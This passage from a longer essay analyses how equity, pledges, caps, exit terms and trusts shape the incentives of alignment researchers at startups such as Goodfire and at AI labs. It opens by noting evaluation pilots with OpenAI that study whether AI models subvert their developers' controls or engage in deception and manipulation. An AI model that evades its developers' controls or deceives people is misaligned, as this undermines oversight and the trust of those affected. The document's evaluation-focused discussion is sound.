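- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain what limited its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
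- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its findings are for both the company and the public.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. He welcomes the programme as a whole but, like other critics, thinks it falls short of OpenAI's earlier commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

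Equity alone can't explain why Goodfire's work is less public than Apollo's. Apollo has been a for-profit company with investors since January 2026, and it still negotiated for public reports. The type of work may explain the difference, since a company hired to help fix a training run has less reason to publish than one hired to judge the result.

### Is this commercial drift?

A critic could argue that Goodfire moved closer to the frontier labs during 2026. In February its chief scientist thought the leading labs were highly unlikely to be major customers. By the summer it was in talks with one of them about a sale, and by November it was sending researchers to work there. Finding faults in training runs could also help OpenAI build more capable models, and many alignment researchers joined startups to avoid doing that.

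But Goodfire had been open from the start to working with companies that build large models. Its early website said its mission was to solve the technical alignment problem, and advertised partnerships with companies training foundation models, the large general models that others adapt for many uses. In February, McGrath had left open the possibility of selling monitoring tools to labs. For alignment research to make the most capable models safer, someone eventually has to apply it to them.

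If OpenAI made a firm offer of $5 billion, a wish for money alone also doesn't easily explain why Goodfire turned it down. Investors who bought shares in February would have made about four times their money in nine months. As an independent company, Goodfire can still study other developers' models, which OpenAI might have stopped. But the refusal doesn't rule out commercial motives. Working inside OpenAI could lead to a larger contract or a better offer, and if Goodfire expects either, it has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

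The question would be easier to settle if we knew how much OpenAI pays, what share of Goodfire's revenue that is, and whether the agreement gives OpenAI exclusive rights to the methods or the first chance to buy the company. If OpenAI pays little and Goodfire can offer the same tools to Anthropic and Google, the drift story looks much weaker.

Goodfire's behaviour over the next year should be even more informative. If it publishes a finding that embarrasses OpenAI, or refuses to let OpenAI train a frontier model with intentional design before the method has passed the tests McGrath described, it will have put alignment ahead of an important customer. If it drops those conditions without publishing good test results, the critics will have been right. Outsiders could also track how much of its research deals with severe risks, but unpublished work would make the count unreliable.

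### Anthropic's stake

Anthropic already owned part of Goodfire when OpenAI sought to buy the startup. Anthropic had bought its stake in the April 2025 round, which was its first direct investment in another company, according to Longterm Wiki. Amodei said at the time that interpretability of this kind was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

The investment is probably too small to matter financially to Anthropic, which is worth more than $1 trillion. Each $1 million invested at a $200 million valuation would have bought 0.5% of Goodfire. After dilution in the next round, that stake would be worth $22 million if Goodfire sold for $5 billion. Anthropic has more to gain from good interpretability research, and more to lose if a rival acquires the team doing it.

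Anthropic's stake in Goodfire creates an awkward situation at OpenAI, where Goodfire's researchers may now see unreleased models. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Strict rules of this kind might reassure OpenAI but could also make it harder for Goodfire's staff to move between projects for competing labs.

### When a lab does buy the team

No well-documented case yet shows what happens to an alignment team's research after a frontier lab buys its company. OpenAI's other purchases suggest that a team's old work may not survive. Analytics Insight reports that OpenAI has largely absorbed the teams it bought, and that Convogo, which made software for executive coaches, agreed to shut down its product as part of the deal. An alignment team might keep its research agenda, because that work would be more useful to OpenAI than coaching software.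 The team's work for other labs would be much less likely to continue.

A lab can also hire a startup's leaders and some of its staff without buying the company. After OpenAI's attempt to buy the coding startup Windsurf failed in 2025, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to hire its chief executive, a co-founder and roughly 40 employees, and to license some of its technology, according to Sacra's *Failed OpenAI Windsurf Acquisition*. Deals like this add risk for a researcher deciding whether to accept a startup's options. If a lab hires her colleagues but not her, she has a stake in a company that has lost its leaders, and her payout depends on how the company shares the money.

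### What did Goodfire's staff want?

None of the reports covers whether Goodfire's employees wanted the sale. The board and the largest shareholders normally decide whether to sell, and someone who owns a fraction of a percent of the company has almost no say.

Many employees would have had good financial reasons to want it. Suppose the April 2025 recruit had vested her whole 0.3% grant. A $5 billion sale would have brought her $13.0 million after exercise costs. If Goodfire stays independent, assume that it later sells for either $20 billion, which would bring her $52.6 million, or $1.25 billion, which would bring her $3.1 million. Leaving aside further dilution and the extra wait, and using the same formula for risk as before, she should prefer independence only if the chance of the larger sale is at least this high:

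| Her wealth apart from the grant | Chance of a $20 billion sale she would need |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 77% |
| $10 million | 54% |
| $50 million | 33% |
| Any amount, if she is indifferent to risk | 20% |

An employee with modest savings would therefore need to be very confident in Goodfire to turn down the money, while a rich colleague or one who planned to give everything away could reasonably take the risk. Someone who had left OpenAI because she distrusted it might have opposed the sale at any price, but another former OpenAI employee might have welcomed the chance to return and study its best models with more computing power. A confidential staff vote before the talks ended would have shown whether most employees favored the sale, and comparing the votes of people with large and small grants would have shown how much the shares mattered.

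## Can equity be designed to recruit researchers without steering their research?

Replacing some equity with cash is the simplest way to make a researcher's pay depend less on the share price. The Goodfire recruit who could have made $13 million from a sale to OpenAI would have had less reason to want that sale if Goodfire had given her fewer shares and more cash. The swap also costs a startup less than it seems to, because cautious people value options at far less than their average payout and so will accept less cash in their place.

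Scholl wants labs to pay risk evaluators in cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted that some of the people who oversee them should not own equity. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article by Weiss, describes how OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept a majority of directors who owned no OpenAI equity, and how Anthropic chose trustees with no financial stake in the company. Neither lab seems to apply such a rule to the employees who test its models.

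An evaluator on a fixed salary still needs the lab to keep employing her. One reader of Scholl's essay suggested paying evaluators nothing until strong evidence proves them right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude good evaluators who have no other income, and that anyone short of money is easier to influence. A worse problem is that if the lab listens to a warning and shelves the model, the accident never happens, and the evaluator may never be able to prove she was right.

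A startup could also let each recruit choose between cash and shares, as Netflix and Shopify have done. The choice can only make an offer more attractive, but it affects who holds the shares. In the earlier example of a 0.3% grant at a young startup, a researcher with $1 million would swap her options for an extra $51,000 a year, while one with $10 million would want $155,000. If the startup offers everyone $100,000, the first takes the cash and the second keeps the options. The shares then become concentrated among the richest staff, who are often the most senior and have the most say over what the company studies. Some people may fear that taking cash looks disloyal, so the managers who assign projects shouldn't know who chose what.

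### Giving the shares to charity

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company gives three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. Early staff could pledge up to half of their grant, while Anthropic's careers page has offered later recruits a match on up to 25% of theirs, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*.

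Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion at $95 a share. If all of the pledged stock is matched at one of the two rates, roughly two-thirds of it must qualify for the higher one. The match would equal about 3% of the company. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the company's giving as a cost to its investors. Anthropic reported the giving as a non-cash expense.

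A binding pledge reduces what an employee personally gains from a higher share price, but the match increases what her charities gain. Suppose she has $10 million of stock and pledges half of it with a three-for-one match. Before the pledge, a 10% rise in the price made her $1 million richer. Now it makes her $500,000 richer and brings her charities $2 million. If she values money for those charities as much as money for herself, she now has two and a half times as much reason to want the price to rise.

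One Anthropic employee who has made a binding pledge of half their equity doubts that it adds much bias, because colleagues have pledged far more money to similar causes. In support of this, a 1% fall in the share price would cost charities about $760 million in pledges and matches, whatever any one employee does with their own shares. The employee also said they never think about equity when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money, and thinks living in San Francisco or Berkeley distorts people's views much more. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

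The employee's point about colleagues is a good defence of taking shares and pledging them, but it counts against matching programs, because when a program gets this large, even a researcher paid entirely in cash has a charitable reason to want a higher share price.

Pledges also differ in how firmly they bind. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder who can revoke a pledge still has the same financial interest in the shares. Binding pledges have a different drawback, because Anthropic's match covers charities but not political giving. The employee who pledged half wondered whether that had been a mistake, since political donations might do more good.

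The shares' value depends on the company until a charity receives and sells them. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI staff had to wait for the company's permission to donate theirs. The Verge's source said that OpenAI was about 18 months late in allowing this, although it had used the prospect of donating shares to attract recruits.

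An alignment startup could copy Anthropic's old terms, which would appeal strongly to people who plan to give their money away. But if a recruit with 0.3% of the company pledged half of it, the startup would have to add another 0.45% for a three-for-one match. It would give up two and a half times as many shares to recruit her, and if she's a committed donor, the match would make her care more about the company's valuation.

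### Windfall equity

Another reader of Scholl's essay proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produces AI that safely makes life much better. Ordinary shares would also be worthless if AI destroyed civilisation, so the difference would matter in less extreme cases, such as when a company gets rich from systems that harm other people. No company appears to have issued windfall equity.

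The condition is hard to write into a contract. Suppose the shares pay out in 2040 if typical incomes have doubled and no AI accident has killed more than 10,000 people. Incomes might double for some other reason, and a model that passed both tests could still cause a disaster in 2041. The contract could instead have a panel decide whether AI has gone well. Recruits would then have to trust strangers to interpret a vague phrase 14 years later, and the company would have a strong interest in who sat on the panel.

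One researcher can hardly affect whether AI goes well for the world, so a payment that depends on that gives her little reason to change her work. Tying the payment to her company's safety record would give her more reason to be careful, but also more reason to hide accidents. If a single report could cancel everyone's shares, she would be very unpopular with her colleagues for writing it.

Windfall equity would be a weak recruiting tool. A researcher who wants an 8% annual return for waiting would value $6 million in 2040 at about $2 million today, or $1 million if she thinks AI has a 50% chance of going well. Letting her sell the shares early would make them more attractive, but then she would care about what investors will pay, which is the problem the design was meant to solve.

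### Terms for people who leave

Better exit terms leave a researcher's stake the same size but make it easier for her to quit if the company asks her to do work she objects to.

Startups commonly give departing employees about three months to exercise their vested options, even if they can't yet sell any shares to cover the exercise price and the tax. A company can allow much longer, as Pinterest did in 2015 when it moved to seven years for employees who had been there at least two. That would let a researcher wait to exercise until there was a buyer for the shares, though she would usually lose the more favourable US tax treatment if she exercised more than three months after leaving.

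Recruits should welcome a longer window for exercising their options after they leave, though it comes at the other shareholders' expense. Carta's figures suggest that most vested options worth more than their exercise price now go back to the company, and with a ten-year window many would not. A longer window also gives former staff a financial interest in the share price for longer. A researcher who leaves a startup for METR might spend years evaluating AI models while holding options in a company that sells safety tools for those models.

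An honest company gives up almost nothing by promising never to take back vested shares. The same is true of leaving out a non-disparagement clause, which Goodfire now does by default. OpenAI's old exit agreements give researchers good reason to ask for both in writing before they join.

These promises have loopholes. A company could let a critic keep her shares but exclude her from every tender offer, so she can't sell them. A broad confidentiality agreement could also stop her from describing a safety problem. The contract should therefore give former staff the same right to sell as current staff and specify which safety concerns they may discuss in public.

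Regular tender offers let researchers reduce their stake without leaving. Recruits like them, but a startup can't promise that investors will want to buy. A large sale can also influence staff just before it closes, as OpenAI's pending tender offer may have done when the board fired Altman. Smaller sales on fixed dates would put less money at risk in any one week. If researchers had to decide a year ahead how much to sell, they also couldn't change the amount in response to a test result that only insiders had seen.

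### Control of the company

OpenAI, Anthropic, Goodfire and Apollo are all public benefit corporations, but Weiss thinks this legal form adds little protection. Courts will accept almost any balance between profit and public benefit if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the public purpose, but there are no reported cases of such a suit in Delaware, where most startups incorporate. Directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off in the long run.

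The form doesn't seem to cost much either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested the form could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, so any discount can't have been large enough to worry recruits.

A cap on returns limits how much investors and employees can make. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their original investment, and anything above the cap was supposed to go to its nonprofit parent. Investors later pushed back, and a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI removing the cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss cites. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, all shareholders have held ordinary stock, apparently with no cap.

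Weiss gives an example of how a cap can backfire. Two people each own half of a company worth $100 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million. An owner without a cap would get $60 million or $45 million, an average of $52.5 million. That is more than the $50 million she has now, so she supports the feature. An owner with a $50 million cap would get $50 million or $45 million. She would lose $2.5 million on average, so she opposes the feature unless she cares enough about the public benefit. A $500 million cap has no effect here, and an owner with a $5 million cap has no financial reason to care either way.

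A researcher whose shares are near their cap is in a similar position to the owner with the $50 million cap. She has little to gain from pushing a product but can still lose money if she publishes a bad test result.

Weiss also expects a cap to make hiring harder, since recruits can get uncapped shares elsewhere. How much harder depends on whom the company wants to hire. The next table shows the earlier 0.3% grant, which has a 5% chance of a $13 million payout, with the payout capped at $3 million.

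| Researcher's other wealth | Value to her without a cap | Value to her with a $3 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $204,000 | $190,000 |
| $10 million | $622,000 | $430,000 |
| $50 million | $892,000 | $498,000 |
| Any amount, if she is indifferent to risk | $1.03 million | $519,000 |

The cap halves the average payout but reduces the grant's value to the researcher with $1 million by only 7%, because she gave little weight to the chance of a very large payout. Lab veterans and people who plan to donate would mind the cap much more.

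**Trusts.** Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the company's directors, and under its founding plan that number grows to a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares for as long as enough of them stay, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. People with fortunes in Anthropic stock can therefore outvote trustees who have no money at stake.

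Even a board with full legal control may have to give in to people it can't replace. In another of Weiss's examples, a product would be worth 5 units to society, or 15 with an extra safety feature. The only investor threatens to withdraw funding unless the company releases the product immediately. Directors who care only about society will release it without the feature, because 5 is better than nothing. Employees can make the same kind of threat, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The board had the legal power to fire Altman but reversed itself within five days.

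Weiss expects investors to pay less for shares in a company whose sale outsiders can block. Famous founders may be able to ignore this. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round, when the median for such rounds was $11 million. A less famous startup would have to consider how a veto affects both investors and recruits. If trustees blocked the $5 billion sale in the earlier example, and the company sold to another buyer for $1.25 billion, the average payout from the 0.3% grant would fall from $1.03 million to about $530,000. An alignment startup may still find the veto worth the lower share prices and payouts, since it could stop a frontier lab from buying the team.

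But a trust or board doesn't change what a researcher owns, so she gains just as much from a higher share price whoever chose the directors. A good board can fund unprofitable research and protect the people who do it, but it will rarely notice that a researcher chose an easier test or decided not to follow up a strange result the week before a sale.

### An offer to a researcher leaving a lab

Suppose a researcher has left a lab with $10 million, and the same young startup offers her $400,000 a year and options on 0.3% of the company. The next table changes one term of the offer at a time. The last column uses the earlier two-project model, in which she divides 250 working days between a product and a study of risks to the public.

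| Change to the offer | Value to her over four years, beyond salary | Days a year on the risk study |
|---|---|---|
| None | $620,000 | 184 |
| $86,000 a year replaces two-thirds of the options | $620,000 | 228 |
| $155,000 a year replaces all the options | $620,000 | 250 |
| $3 million cap on her payout | $430,000 | 184, or 250 once she is well above the cap |
| Binding pledge of half, with a three-for-one match | $380,000, plus the gifts | 217, or 85 if she values the gifts like her own money |
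| Ten years to exercise after leaving | $620,000 or more | 184 |
| Trustees choose the board | $620,000 or less | 184 |

The figure for the matched pledge is low because the model adds the charities' gains to hers. Together they would own 0.66% of the company, so each day on the product would be worth $264 to her instead of $106. A real donor might care more about the risk study than the model assumes, which would raise the number of days she spends on it.

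Replacing two-thirds of the options with cash looks like the best deal. She gets 44 more days a year for the risk study and likes the offer just as much. Over four years, the startup pays her about $345,000 in cash and keeps options with an average payout of $690,000. Doing this for 50 such researchers would take $4.3 million a year, which is affordable after a $150 million funding round but a strain after a $7 million one. She might also reasonably ask for the ten-year window and the written promises about vested shares and public criticism, since they make it easier for her to leave and place little burden on the company.

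These terms do much less to help the startup compete with a lab. The same researcher would value the risky $6 million lab grant from the earlier example at about $5.4 million, so she would still need other reasons to choose the startup.

Her shares in her old lab may be a bigger problem than her shares in the startup. The startup might ask her to study that lab's models, and if half of her $10 million is still in lab stock, a 10% fall in its price would cost her $500,000. The startup could require her to sell the stock first. But if nearly all of the $5 million is profit and she pays 30% tax, selling would make about $1.5 million in tax due sooner, more than twice what the startup's whole grant is worth to her.
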